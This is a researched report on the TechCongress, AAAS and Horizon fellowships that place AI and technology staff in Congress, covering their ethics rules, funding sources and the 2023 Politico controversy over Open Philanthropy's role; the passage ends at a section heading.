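# Technology fellowships that place AI staff in Congress: TechCongress, AAAS and Horizon

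## Why do outside groups pay for technology staff in Congress, and how does a fellowship work?

A congressional fellow works in the United States Congress for a fixed term, often about a year, while an outside organization pays their salary. Three nonprofit programs fund fellows who understand technology, including artificial intelligence. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a scientific society, runs the oldest program and has funded fellows in Congress and federal agencies for about fifty years. TechCongress has sent technologists to congressional offices since 2016, according to *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, 2023, Politico). The newest program, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, trains people mostly from AI and biotechnology and places them in Congress, federal departments and think tanks. The host office (the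 congressional office, committee, agency or think tank where a fellow works) supervises the fellow but does not pay their salary.

### Who handles AI in Congress

Each senator and representative has a personal office, whose staff deal with constituents and advise the member on every subject that comes to a vote. Committees have separate staff, who specialize in the committee's field, draft bills and run investigations. A House member may employ up to 18 permanent staff and four others, such as part-time or temporary workers, under the Committee on House Administration's *Members' Congressional Handbook* (2026). With so few people, an aide in a personal office usually covers several subjects.

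AI is normally one of several issues that a congressional staffer handles. Technical knowledge tends to start with committee staff, who write briefings that personal staff then interpret and adjust to their own member's priorities, according to Irwin (2026), in *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign Congress is...*. The majority party hires most of the committee specialists, so many of them are replaced when control changes. In October 2026 Irwin found that no House member appeared to employ a staffer who worked only on AI. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, was about to become the exception by recruiting an AI fellow for the Congress that opens in January 2027. He sits on none of the committees that handle the major AI bills, which gives him more reason than most to want his own specialist. Irwin's finding covers only people whom House members employ directly, and leaves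 out committee staff, the Senate, and fellows on an outside payroll.

The House had 2,233 committee staff in 1992 and 1,170 in 2023, a drop of nearly half, according to Congressional Research Service figures charted in *Congressional Staffing Is the Biggest Tech Policy Problem No One Talks About* (Lenhart, 2026). Most of the loss came in a single year. Republicans won the House in 1994 after promising in their Contract with America to cut committee staff by a third, and the count fell from 1,947 that year to 1,258 in 1995. It has never risen much above 1,500 since. The figures cover staff on all subjects, so they don't show how many of the lost posts involved technology.

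Lenhart, who worked in Congress as a technologist and aide from 2020 to 2023, gives an example of what a well-staffed committee can do. Over 16 months, a House subcommittee investigating competition in digital markets collected nearly 1.3 million documents and interviewed more than 240 people, including market participants and former employees of the companies. A personal office with one aide covering technology along with other subjects could not attempt an investigation of that size.

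Congress also lost its own source of technical analysis in 1995, when the new Speaker, Newt Gingrich, closed the Office of Technology Assessment. For two decades, this nonpartisan office had advised lawmakers on new technologies and on questions from acid rain to the accuracy of polygraph tests. Max Moran (2026) argues in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* that the office gave members somewhere to turn besides the industry, and he wants Congress to rebuild it. The founder of TechCongress, a former congressional aide, blames the closure for much of today's shortage. He told Bordelon that he once had to take his questions about a cybersecurity bill to a big technology company because he could find nobody in Congress able to answer them.

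The shortage is not the only reason for these fellowships, since AAAS was placing fellows long before the cuts of 1995. A fellow also gives a host office expertise at almost no cost, and in the House, fellows do not count toward the limit on a member's staff. One fellow described the appeal as "a year's worth of free work from some very competent people," in *The Insidious (and Totally Legal?) Way That Industry Has Infiltrated Congress*, an investigation by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO).

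Horizon's executive director, Remco Zwetsloot, gives a different reason in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). While recruiting for a think tank in 2019, he met many people who knew the technology well but had no policy experience. Hiring them was risky, and it was often easier to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI. On this view, there are qualified candidates and there may be jobs for them, but candidates and employers do not find each other. A fellowship can fix that by giving both a trial period that a third party pays for, but it cannot create a permanent post for the fellow to move into.

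### From selection to departure

Horizon's program, as Zwetsloot described it in November 2023, has three phases. Before the first phase, Horizon selects its fellows, looking for people with technical knowledge who want to stay in public service and would accept a government salary later on. The first phase is about ten weeks of part-time, mostly online training on how the policy world works, who the main players are and how to write for policymakers. Guest speakers with government experience give advice.

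In the second phase, the fellow talks to possible host offices about their needs and the fellow's own interests. A placement goes ahead only if both sides want it. In the third phase, Horizon pays for the fellow to work full time at the host office for one or two years. Some fellows spend one year at a think tank and one in Congress or the executive branch.

Horizon pays but, by Zwetsloot's account, does not direct the work. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the fellow and the host office decide together what the fellow does. Horizon checks in occasionally, offers career guidance and helps the fellow look for a permanent job at the end. This is the program's own description, and it covers formal control, meaning who assigns the tasks and reads the drafts. It does not cover how far training and selection shape what a fellow brings to the office.

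TechCongress places fellows only in Congress. According to its recruitment notice for the 2027 class, fellows choose a placement together with the program and then report directly to a senior aide, such as the legislative director of a personal office or the staff director of a committee (TechCongress, 2026). Fellows do much the same daily work as regular staff. They research policy, explain technical issues to members and colleagues, write legislation, prepare hearings and help with investigations. The program also requires them to write and speak periodically about their experience. Early-career fellows serve from January to October, and mid-career fellows serve through December.

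Horizon recruits specialists in particular emerging technologies, while the founder of TechCongress told Bordelon that an applicant who wants to work only on AI is "a red flag."

AAAS fellows often come through partner organizations. POGO found in 2016 that partners such as the American Chemical Society recruit, choose and sponsor their own fellows, and that AAAS helps those fellows find offices. AAAS also sponsors some fellows itself. In 2023 it assembled the Rapid Response Cohort, a group of six AI fellows in the Senate, in about two months because its next regular class would not start until September 2024. AAAS's chief program officer told Bordelon that the AI companies helping to fund the cohort had no influence over who became a fellow or which office each one joined.

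Whether fellows can stay on after the fellowship depends heavily on whether the host office has money to hire them. TechCongress's founder estimated in 2023 that about two-thirds of its fellows would like to stay in Congress and just under a third are able to. Since these fellows and offices have already met, the gap suggests that a lack of introductions is not the only obstacle to hiring. Kevin Kosar, who studies Congress at the American Enterprise Institute, a center-right think tank, complained to Bordelon that fellows typically leave within a year or two and the office has to start again with someone new.

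### The legal basis

The text of the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 does not cover fellows in committees or members' offices, although Politico and the Washington Examiner have cited it as the law behind these fellowships. The Act allows employees of state and local governments, universities and certain nonprofits to work temporarily in a "Federal agency" for up to two years, with a possible extension of two more. Title 5 of the U.S. Code defines that term to cover executive agencies, military departments, the courts and a few legislative support bodies, such as the Library of Congress and the Congressional Budget Office, but it does not list congressional committees or members' offices.

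The Office of Personnel Management, the federal government's personnel agency, may add "similar agencies" of the legislative branch to the list. But a senator's office is not much like the Library of Congress, and fellows in a senator's office do not need the Act. The Act does fit placements in the executive branch, such as Horizon's at the Department of Defense, which may be why coverage of congressional placements mentions it.

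Fellows in Congress rely on an exception to rules against private money. The House banned private support for official work in 1977, after a commission concluded that a "wall" should stand between official and unofficial funds, as the House Ethics Committee recounted in a 1990 letter to members. The same year, an ethics panel decided that the ban covered donated labor as well as cash, but made an exception for internships, fellowships and similar programs that mainly educate the participant and give no undue advantage to special interests. The Senate has a similar ban and exception. The Senate Select Committee on Ethics' *Code of Official Conduct Training* (2026) summarizes the rule as "Senate work = Senate pays" and lists educational fellowships among the exceptions.

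Fellows' work fits poorly with the requirement that a fellowship be mainly educational. The Senate Select Committee on Ethics' *Prohibition of Unofficial Office Accounts* bars using a Senate fellowship to perform the core functions of Senate employees, yet TechCongress promises its fellows duties much like those of other congressional staff. The work can still be educational, because people learn legislative work by doing it. But the supervising senator, who decides whether a program is mainly educational, also benefits from the fellow's free labor.

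The Senate and House define fellows differently. In the Senate, a fellow can be anyone who holds a fellowship from an outside body such as a foundation, according to the Senate Select Committee on Ethics' *Guide for Administrators* (2021). The House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022) defines a fellow as a person in an established mid-career education program who continues to draw their usual pay from a sponsoring employer. That definition fits a company scientist on leave better than a recent graduate on a TechCongress stipend. But the House seems to read it loosely, since one of the manual's examples approves a visiting fellow whose only income is a stipend from an educational program.

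House members may select or approve the fellows who work for them, so the host office makes the final decision on a match. Members may not raise money for a program that places fellows in their own offices, or give a fellow duties that would directly or indirectly benefit the sponsor, other than by broadening the fellow's knowledge. For example, the House Ethics Committee says a scientist on a drug company's payroll may work as a fellow for the Science Committee but may not work on legislation that would directly benefit the company.

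The Senate restricts outside-funded fellows from working on issues related to their funder's interest, but a single page of the Select Committee on Ethics' guidance gives two versions of who is covered. One covers only fellows paid mainly by a single company, individual or industry, so a program with many donors might be exempt. The other covers fellows funded by any outside entity. The page also does not define "interest", so it is unclear whether a foundation with strong views on AI policy but nothing to sell has one.

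The Senate and House also differ in enforcement. Anyone who works full time for the Senate for more than 90 days in a year without being a government employee must agree in writing to follow its code of conduct. House rules technically cannot bind a fellow the House does not pay. The House Ethics Committee recommends that offices get a promise of good conduct, and the Committee on House Administration "strongly" encourages a written agreement, but neither is required.

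The widest gap is in disclosure. Under Rule 41 in the *United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress*, the supervisor of an outside-funded fellow who stays more than four weeks must report who pays the fellow and how much. The supervisor files when the fellow starts, at the end of each quarter and when the fellow leaves, and the public can inspect the reports. Fellows must disclose their own finances only if they earn at least $151,661, the 2026 threshold, which is well above the pay that Horizon and TechCongress have quoted.

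Compliance with the Senate rule was poor when POGO examined it. The group reviewed all 2,014 forms on public file in April 2016 and found that about 27 percent lacked the source of the fellow's pay and about 24 percent lacked the amount. Some offices had filed no forms for fellows listed among sponsors' alumni. Even a complete form may reveal little about the original donor. Some fellows in the AAAS program named AAAS as the source of their pay and others named the partner society, and the rule does not clearly require anyone to trace the money beyond the organization that pays the fellow.

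The House had no such forms to examine in 2016. Its committees publish monthly staff reports. The Committee on House Administration's *Committees' Congressional Handbook* (2026) requires these reports to name employees and staff on loan from government agencies, but doesn't mention fellows in that requirement.

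## Who founded, runs and pays for the three programs?

The Senate's forms often list only the organization that pays a fellow. Finding the original donors requires tax returns, foundations' grant lists and the programs' statements to reporters. AAAS gets most of its fellowship money from government agencies, foundations and other nonprofits. TechCongress relies on several large foundations, and Horizon began with money from a single grantmaker.

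### AAAS

AAAS sent its first seven fellows to Congress in 1973. Fifty years later it was placing more than 270 scientists and engineers a year across Congress and the federal agencies, Bordelon reported. That is many times the size of a TechCongress class, but AAAS covers all of science and rarely sets up fellowships for a single issue.

Federal agencies are among the AAAS program's main funders, so the program is exposed to the cuts in agency budgets and staff since 2025. Scientific societies sponsor many of its congressional fellowships, which should therefore be less vulnerable than the agency ones.

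The idea for the Rapid Response Cohort, the six AI fellows of 2023, came from Craig Mundie, a longtime AAAS member and former Microsoft executive. He was still advising Microsoft's chief executive and was also a strategic advisor to OpenAI. At a dinner in July 2023, he asked Sudip Parikh, the chief executive of AAAS, whether the next class of fellows would have any focus on AI. Mundie argued that Congress's interest in AI legislation was a "once in a hundred years phenomenon" and that the next regular class would arrive too late.

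Parikh agreed. By October the six fellows were working in the personal offices of Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds, Ron Wyden, Bill Cassidy and Mark Kelly and on the staff of the Senate Banking Committee. Five of them had doctorates, and two had worked for big technology companies.

Mundie also helped raise the money. He wrote to friends, many of whom ran AI companies, and put in a "small amount" himself. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia together supplied about 35 percent of the cohort's funding, enough to pay for roughly two of the six fellows if each cost the same. Foundations, nonprofits and individuals gave the rest, including $150,000 from Horizon that Zwetsloot described as "leftover general funds."

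Mundie told Bordelon that he had acted entirely on his own initiative and had not discussed the plan in advance with any company he worked with. An OpenAI spokesperson agreed that he had not acted on the company's behalf, and Microsoft declined to comment. Whatever the companies knew in advance, Mundie proposed the plan, chose its timing and did much of the fundraising, and he has current ties to two of the five corporate donors.

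The arrangement was unusual for AAAS. Google and OpenAI said they had never given it a grant before, and none of the five companies contributed to its wider fellowship program that year. The 35 percent figure therefore applies to only six people out of more than 270. AAAS has since renamed the group the Legislative Branch Cohort in AI. The 2023 figure does not show who pays for the later fellows.

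### TechCongress

Travis Moore founded TechCongress in 2015, after six years working for Henry Waxman, a House Democrat from California. Moore had been legislative director for Waxman, a former chairman of the Energy and Commerce Committee, which handles much of the House's technology legislation. When Moore had to work out Waxman's position on a cybersecurity bill, the Cyber Intelligence Sharing and Protection Act, he went to a technology company for answers.

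TechCongress's staff page still lists Moore as executive director. The managing director, Amy Studdart, was previously interim director of the Oversight Board, which reviews content decisions on Facebook and Instagram.

LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and the Ford Foundation provided TechCongress's seed funding, according to *TechCongress Foundation*, a profile on InfluenceWatch, a website run by the conservative Capital Research Center. TechCongress says a crowdfunding campaign in June 2015 and a small grant from the Shuttleworth Foundation that summer also kept it going while it tested the idea. New America, a Washington think tank, housed the project until 2021, when TechCongress became an independent nonprofit.

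TechCongress no longer accepts corporate contributions, and foundations have become its main visible source of money. The Packard Foundation gave $450,000 in 2023 and again in 2026, according to its *TechCongress Foundation*. The Hewlett Foundation gave $250,000 in September 2024, according to its *TechCongress*. Both foundations are named after the founders of Hewlett-Packard but are independent of the company. Cause IQ, a database of nonprofits, also lists $615,000 from the Ford Foundation and $622,825 from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation.

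TechCongress took in $4.6 million in 2024 against an operating budget of $2.9 million, and no funder supplied half or more of its revenue, according to Impala's *TechCongress Foundation*.

The ban on corporate contributions has limits. TechCongress lists among its partners Quorum, a company that lets fellows use its legislative tracking software, and Wiley Rein, a law firm that gives TechCongress free legal help. The ban also doesn't stop people who made their money in technology from giving as individuals. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation, for example, manages donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts whose holders recommend grants. Public filings need to name only the charity that manages the account. The $622,825 may have come from such a fund, in which case the public record does not identify the donor.

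Mid-career fellows, who need at least eight years of work or postgraduate study, received a stipend of $96,720 for 2026, according to TechCongress' *Apply to Our Fellowship Programs*. TechCongress had 14 fellows in 2025 and hoped to recruit 20 for 2026. To broaden its applicant pool, it invited applications from experts in digital service delivery, climate technology, criminal justice and space science.

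TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* lists placements for 15 of the 16 fellows who arrived in January 2026. Ten went to personal offices and five to committees. Eight work for Democrats and six for Republicans, and the list gives no party for the fellow at the House Appropriations Committee. Nine have AI in their listed duties, usually alongside other subjects such as privacy, energy or quantum computing. TechCongress had placed 140 people in congressional offices by February 2026, according to QOSHE's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026).

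#### The AI Security Fellowship

In late 2023, Moore told Bordelon that AI-only applicants were a red flag and that TechCongress avoided fellowships centered on a specific technology. By mid-2024, TechCongress was recruiting for one, the AI Safety Fellowship.

TechCongress announced the new program as a one-time, 12-month fellowship in federal agencies rather than Congress, with possible placements at the departments of Commerce, State, Energy and Homeland Security. Fellows were to start in August or September 2024 and help agencies carry out President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, for example by assessing threats or advising on tests of AI models. The stipend was $190,000, nearly twice what a mid-career fellow in Congress received for 2026. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, partway through the planned fellowship year.

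TechCongress explained the exception as a stopgap that would show agencies the value of hiring their own experts. It had tried this approach in 2020 with a fellowship in digital services for Congress, and the House later created and funded a permanent digital service. TechCongress also promised not to run the AI program again.

The program's page, TechCongress' *AI Security Fellowship*, now uses that name but still lists the 2024 starting dates and marks applications as closed. The listing is therefore left over from 2024 and doesn't show that TechCongress has begun placing AI-only fellows in Congress. Even so, the program was an exception to the policy Moore had described a few months earlier. The announcement does not name a funder.

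### Horizon

Horizon grew out of a trial program run by Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025. Zwetsloot already knew Open Philanthropy's staff. After a doctorate in political science and a few months as a contractor at OpenAI, he had helped launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University think tank funded mainly by Open Philanthropy.

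Zwetsloot had never run a nonprofit and had no legal entity for one, he told The Chronicle of Philanthropy, so Open Philanthropy agreed to incubate the fellowship while he ran it independently. The first class, in 2022, had 15 fellows working on AI or biosecurity in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks, according to Open Philanthropy, which provided almost $3 million for them, or nearly $200,000 per fellow.

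Horizon became a separate nonprofit that year, with Zwetsloot as executive director and Joan Gass as managing director. Helen Toner, who was also on OpenAI's board at the time, was the third board member. The 2024 tax return still listed Zwetsloot and Gass in their posts, according to Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a profile drawn from tax filings. Toner was no longer listed among the officers and directors, who included four new unpaid members.

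Horizon has raised its pay since 2023, when most fellows earned $105,000 a year and junior fellows, mostly recent graduates, earned $70,000. The rates are now $113,000 and $75,000, plus $15,000 for health care and smaller allowances for training and moving. Before those extras, a full Horizon fellow earns about 17 percent more than a mid-career TechCongress fellow did in 2026.

The program began with 15 fellows. By July 2026, it had more than 100 fellows and alumni, according to Opportunity Desk (2026). That number includes people placed in agencies and think tanks, so it is not directly comparable with the 140 fellows TechCongress has sent to Congress.

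Horizon has also added a part-time, remote program called the Career Accelerator, which helps people at any stage of their career move into AI policy. It offers training, mentors and grants of up to $100,000 per participant, according to Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Program Director (Career Accelerator)*. The largest grants nearly equal a fellow's annual pay.

#### How much came from Good Ventures?

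Moskovitz and Tuna do much of their giving through their foundation, Good Ventures. It is the largest named donor to Horizon in Grantable's list of grants, which also comes from tax filings.

| Funder | Recorded grants to Horizon, 2022–2024 | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Good Ventures | $11.8 million | 39% |
| National Philanthropic Trust | $7.5 million | 25% |
| Silicon Valley Community Foundation | $6.5 million | 21% |
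| Vanguard Charitable | $3.4 million | 11% |
| Seven others | $0.9 million | 3% |
| **Total** | **$30.1 million** | |

The grants in the table total about $1.6 million more than the contributions Horizon reported for 2022 to 2024. Horizon reported contributions of $11.9 million in 2022, according to Siviq's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, and $3.9 million in 2023, according to Cause IQ. Its revenue in 2024 was $13.1 million, of which about $0.5 million was investment income. That leaves roughly $28.4 million in contributions over the three years. One or more of the grants may have arrived after 2024, or the database may contain an error. Good Ventures gave about 42 percent of the contributions Horizon reported.

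Grantable's 2023 date for the Good Ventures grant also needs correcting. Horizon's contributions for 2022 were $11,937,990, exactly the sum of the $11,837,990 Good Ventures grant and $100,000 from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund. Horizon therefore almost certainly counted the grant as income in 2022 and had no other donors that year. The 2022 total cannot also include the $6.5 million from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation that Grantable assigns to that year.

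The earlier date matters for judging how much Horizon depended on Open Philanthropy. Horizon spent about $9.7 million from 2022 through 2024, less than it received in 2022 alone. The first grants could therefore have covered all of Horizon's spending in its first three years, so a share of around 40 percent understates the importance of this money.

At the end of 2024, Horizon had net assets of $19.9 million, enough for nearly four years of spending at that year's rate. Grantable lists no second grant from Good Ventures. Zwetsloot said in 2023 that the launch grants would fund Horizon for a while, but that it had to raise money from a wide range of sources. The later contributions fit that plan, although the records do not show how varied the sources were.

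#### What donor-advised funds leave unknown

About $17.7 million of the recorded grants, or 59 percent, came from organizations that manage donor-advised funds. These include the three large funders below Good Ventures in the table and two smaller ones. A donor to such a fund gives money to the charity that manages it, takes the tax deduction immediately and can recommend grants later. The charity legally owns the money and is listed as the giver in its tax return. Horizon must report its large contributors to the tax authorities, but the public version of the filing omits their names.

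These records therefore don't show whether the $17.7 million came from many unconnected people or from two or three. Some of it could have come from executives at AI companies, or from Moskovitz and Tuna themselves. The Good Ventures figure is only the minimum the couple gave. Based on the recorded grants, their share could be anywhere from 39 percent to about 98 percent.

The top of that range is unlikely, because Horizon has other donors. The Chronicle of Philanthropy named the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund and the Maurice Amado Foundation among its supporters in 2023. Grantable lists $25,000 from the Amado foundation but nothing from the Lonsdale fund, whose gift may have come through one of the managing charities. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an assessment written for donors, recommends giving to Horizon, and some of the unnamed donors may have followed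 advice of this kind. Horizon could settle the question by naming its large donors, at least those who agree to it.

#### Money between the programs

Horizon has also funded the other two programs. According to Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, besides its $150,000 for AAAS, Horizon has given $240,000 to TechCongress and $544,000 to the Federation of American Scientists, which has funded technology staff in federal agencies. Impala does not date the TechCongress money, but Horizon made no grants in 2022 and only about $147,000 in grants in 2024, so TechCongress must have received at least $93,000 of it in 2023.

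By the end of 2023, Good Ventures and the Open Philanthropy Action Fund had provided about three-quarters of all contributions to Horizon. Some of their money therefore probably reached AAAS and TechCongress through Horizon, although neither program would need to list Open Philanthropy as a donor. The sums were small for TechCongress, since $240,000 is about 5 percent of its 2024 revenue. Fellows from the two programs also toured Capitol Hill together in January 2026 and attended the same launch event, where TechCongress introduced its new class to congressional offices looking for a fellow.

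## What did Politico report in 2023, and how did the programs respond?

Open Philanthropy's role in the Horizon fellowship became a public controversy on October 13, 2023, when Politico published Brendan Bordelon's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy, through Horizon, was paying more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Some of the fellows worked for the senators leading Congress's plans to regulate AI.

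Bordelon presented the fellowship as part of a larger network, funded by Open Philanthropy, that wanted Washington to focus on catastrophic AI risk, meaning the risk that advanced AI causes mass harm or human extinction. Open Philanthropy has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good. Part of that movement prioritizes catastrophic AI risk.

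### What the article documented

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied on Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young for AI legislation, and each had a Horizon fellow. Senator Richard Blumenthal also had a Horizon fellow, who had worked at OpenAI immediately before coming to Congress. Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley had proposed requiring companies to get a government license to develop advanced AI.

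Bordelon asked the host offices what their fellows did.

| Host office | Fellow's field | What the office told Politico |
|---|---|---|
| Sen. Heinrich (D-N.M.) | AI | The fellow works under senior aides, and the senator decides policy |
| Sen. Rounds (R-S.D.) | AI | No reply |
| Sen. Young (R-Ind.) | Biosecurity | The fellow has "limited involvement in AI policymaking" |
| Sen. Blumenthal (D-Conn.) | AI | Would not say whether the fellow worked on AI licensing |
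| House Science Committee | AI | The fellow works under policy staff on the committee's AI priorities |
| Senate Commerce Committee | AI | The fellow worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act and later joined the staff |

The more than a dozen fellows include those in agencies and think tanks. Bordelon identified six host offices in Congress. Six is a small number for a network that "took over Washington," but four of them belonged to senators with leading roles in AI legislation.

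The evidence about the fellows' work was weaker. Photographs from a closed Senate forum on AI in September 2023 showed at least two Horizon fellows in the room, which is evidence of access. Bordelon also quoted Open Philanthropy's *Technology Policy Fellowship*, a recruitment page that listed "drafting legislation" and "educating members and colleagues on technology issues" among a congressional fellow's likely activities. But the page was written for applicants and does not show what any fellow later did. The article did not trace any provision of a bill to a fellow.

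Bordelon also documented Open Philanthropy's ties to two leading AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI a $30 million grant in 2017. A year earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had led a $50 million investment in Asana, the software company that Dustin Moskovitz ran. OpenAI and Asana also shared a board member.

The ties to Anthropic were closer. Moskovitz was among the investors who put $124 million into the company in 2021. Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's work on AI governance, held one of the four seats on Anthropic's board. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive and its director of AI strategy at the time, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

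Moskovitz, and probably Karnofsky's household, stood to gain financially if Anthropic did well. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, said the OpenAI grant was for safety research and bought no shares. Altman's investment gave him a stake in Moskovitz's company, which is the reverse of what critics feared. Bordelon did not mention that Helen Toner had served on the boards of both Horizon and OpenAI in 2022, which was a more direct link between the two.

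### Conflict of interest

Tim Stretton, who directs POGO's work on congressional oversight, told Politico that fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has specific policy interests. He said they also should not draft bills or educate lawmakers on subjects where the funder could gain. He described Horizon's fellows as staffers the AI industry was inserting into Congress, which he called a conflict of interest.

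Levine replied that it was "misguided" to think that money motivated Open Philanthropy, its funders or its grantees. He added that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic despite his board seat. Moskovitz said he had invested in Anthropic for the same reason he made grants, to address the safety and security of powerful AI, and promised to put any returns into his philanthropy.

If Moskovitz keeps that promise, rules that favor Anthropic would not make him richer, but they would still give his philanthropy more to spend. The replies also leave most of Stretton's objection unanswered, because his rule covers policy interests as well as financial ones. Open Philanthropy stated such an interest on its recruitment page, where it called managing the long-term effects of AI and biotechnology one of its top priorities and said that US policy would shape both technologies.

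But Stretton's rule would also affect many fellowships besides Horizon's. The American Chemical Society sponsors fellows through AAAS, and chemists have policy interests too. Applied evenly, the rule would keep many scientific societies' fellows from working on the subjects they know best. Anyone who objects only to Horizon needs another reason, such as the funder's ties to particular companies or the number of Horizon fellows in offices that write AI policy.

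Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's executive director, told Politico that the program was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals" and did not direct fellows to particular offices. Horizon's recruitment material for the 2027 class is consistent with his claim about offices. Fellows decide which host organizations to pursue, and most get several offers, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). Horizon helps with introductions, application feedback and interview practice, so it can affect where fellows go without assigning them. An introduction to one office may matter more than general advice about another.

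Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon works independently of its donors and refuses money from anyone who appears to want to influence "specific policy outcomes" through the fellowship. Horizon also says it takes no corporate or government funding, according to a 2026 profile by fundsforNGOs, a website about grants.

The donor policy would exclude a company that wanted help passing a particular bill. A funder that wants more people in government who worry about a particular problem could still give, because that aim is broad and not a specific outcome. Open Philanthropy had such an aim when it started the program. The stated purpose in the 2021 call for the first class, *Apply to the new Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship*, was to "grow the community of people" working where US policy met Open Philanthropy's own priorities.

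#### The companies behind the AAAS cohort

Stretton had a stronger case in December 2023, when Bordelon reported on five technology companies helping to pay for AAAS's Rapid Response Cohort in the Senate. Stretton said most people would be concerned if Bank of America or Chase paid for staff on the Banking Committee. The five companies sell AI products or the chips that run them, so they have a direct commercial interest that a foundation lacks.

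AAAS responded that the companies did not choose the fellows or their offices. Google, IBM, Nvidia and OpenAI also said they had no part in selecting, training or placing anyone. If so, no company could place a loyal former employee in a particular senator's office. But Stretton was objecting to who funded the fellows and what they worked on, and a donor to an AI cohort knows in advance that the fellows will work on AI.

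Craig Mundie, who had proposed the cohort, defended the companies' support on other grounds, saying that good policy on a new technology requires talking to the people who build it. But Congress can consult AI companies without letting them pay its staff.

Corporate sponsorship was more visible at the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation, which had technology fellows in the offices of Representatives Barbara Lee and Bennie Thompson, one "presented by" Google and the other by Facebook. Both companies denied influencing the choice of fellow or office. Zach Graves, who runs the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-center technology policy group, told Bordelon that the arrangement was probably legal but "almost certainly" unethical.

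TechCongress could answer the complaint about corporate money more simply, because it no longer accepts any. Its founder, Travis Moore, also argued that fellows who understand technology help offices resist lobbying and become "firmer checks on special interests." This is plausible, since an aide who can ask a colleague to explain a bill has less need to ask a technology company, as Moore once did. But Moore offered no measure of how often this happens, and the argument would apply equally to a well-informed fellow from Horizon or AAAS.

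Graves preferred permanent staff but considered fellowships a valuable stopgap while Congress would not fund permanent positions. An aide to Senator Ron Wyden, who had a fellow from the AAAS cohort, similarly called fellowships an "essential pathway" for recruiting experts but said Wyden wanted more money for staff so that offices would need fewer fellowships.

### Hidden sponsorship

David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, told Politico that paying fellows through Horizon looked like an attempt to hide their ties to Open Philanthropy, effective altruism or AI companies. He asked readers to imagine AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobbying group, using a seemingly separate foundation to pay for foreign policy experts in congressional offices.

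Horizon and Open Philanthropy gave a more ordinary explanation. Levine said Horizon's founders worked as consultants to Open Philanthropy until they could set up a legal entity and pay fellows themselves. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the relationship had been "really hands-off" from the beginning, and that the plan had always been for Open Philanthropy to become one of several funders.

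Open Philanthropy disclosed its support for the first class. In 2022, it published a list of all 15 fellows and their host offices. In a grant record on its website, it gave the total cost and said that the money went directly to fellows and some of their hosts. Horizon's website also carried biographies of later fellows, which Bordelon used in his reporting. These disclosures are hard to reconcile with a plan to conceal the connection.

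But the new arrangement did make the original donor harder to see, because once Horizon paid the fellows, a Senate disclosure form could name only Horizon. Horizon's website identified the fellows in October 2023, but Levine would not say how much Open Philanthropy had spent on them since the first class, because the number was "in flux." Zwetsloot did not answer when Politico asked what share of Horizon's current funding came from Open Philanthropy. Judging by tax records, it was about three-quarters through the end of 2023.

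### Did the program select for beliefs?

Zwetsloot told Politico that Horizon does not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks and that its fellows disagree about them. Levine said that Open Philanthropy "did not play an active role in screening, training, or placement," even while Horizon's founders were its consultants.

Bordelon found a program document that Open Philanthropy had last updated in August 2022. It invited people who shared Open Philanthropy's interest in "global catastrophic risks" and the long-term effects of technology. But it also said the program valued "ideological diversity" and did not expect fellows to hold any particular worldview. By October 2023, Horizon's fellowship page no longer contained the language about shared interests.

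The calls for applicants on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, set a clearer condition. The 2021 call listed three criteria besides seniority: "sufficient alignment with Open Phil's longtermist interests and priorities," an aptitude for policy work, and some knowledge of emerging technology. Longtermism is the view that improving the distant future should be a major moral priority.

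A year later, *Apply to the Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship* (2022) dropped the word "longtermist" and asked instead for sufficient alignment with Open Philanthropy's priorities "in AI, biosecurity, and other global risks." That call recruited the second class, for placements in 2023, so the fellows in the Senate when Bordelon's article appeared had almost certainly applied under one of these two calls.

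Zwetsloot's denial may have been accurate for Horizon's selection process in October 2023, but given the earlier calls, it probably does not describe how the program chose those fellows. Agreeing that AI and pandemics deserve more attention is different from believing that AI may cause human extinction, but the program's critics were worried about priorities, and the calls made priorities a criterion. Levine's statement does not settle the matter either, because it concerns who did the screening, and consultants could have applied Open Philanthropy's criterion without its staff choosing anyone.

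The program seems to have applied the criterion loosely to its first class. According to Open Philanthropy, one fellow who had studied algorithmic fairness went to the Center for Democracy and Technology to work on equity in public technology. Another, at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, had worked on AI bias and been an organizer for Data for Black Lives, a civil rights group. In September 2023 that group helped hold a Capitol Hill briefing on the harms of existing AI, as part of the opposition to Open Philanthropy's agenda that Bordelon described. So the program did not exclude people who cared about present harms. But only two of the 15 fellows went to Congress, and both of the fellows described here went elsewhere.

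### Present harms and AI licensing

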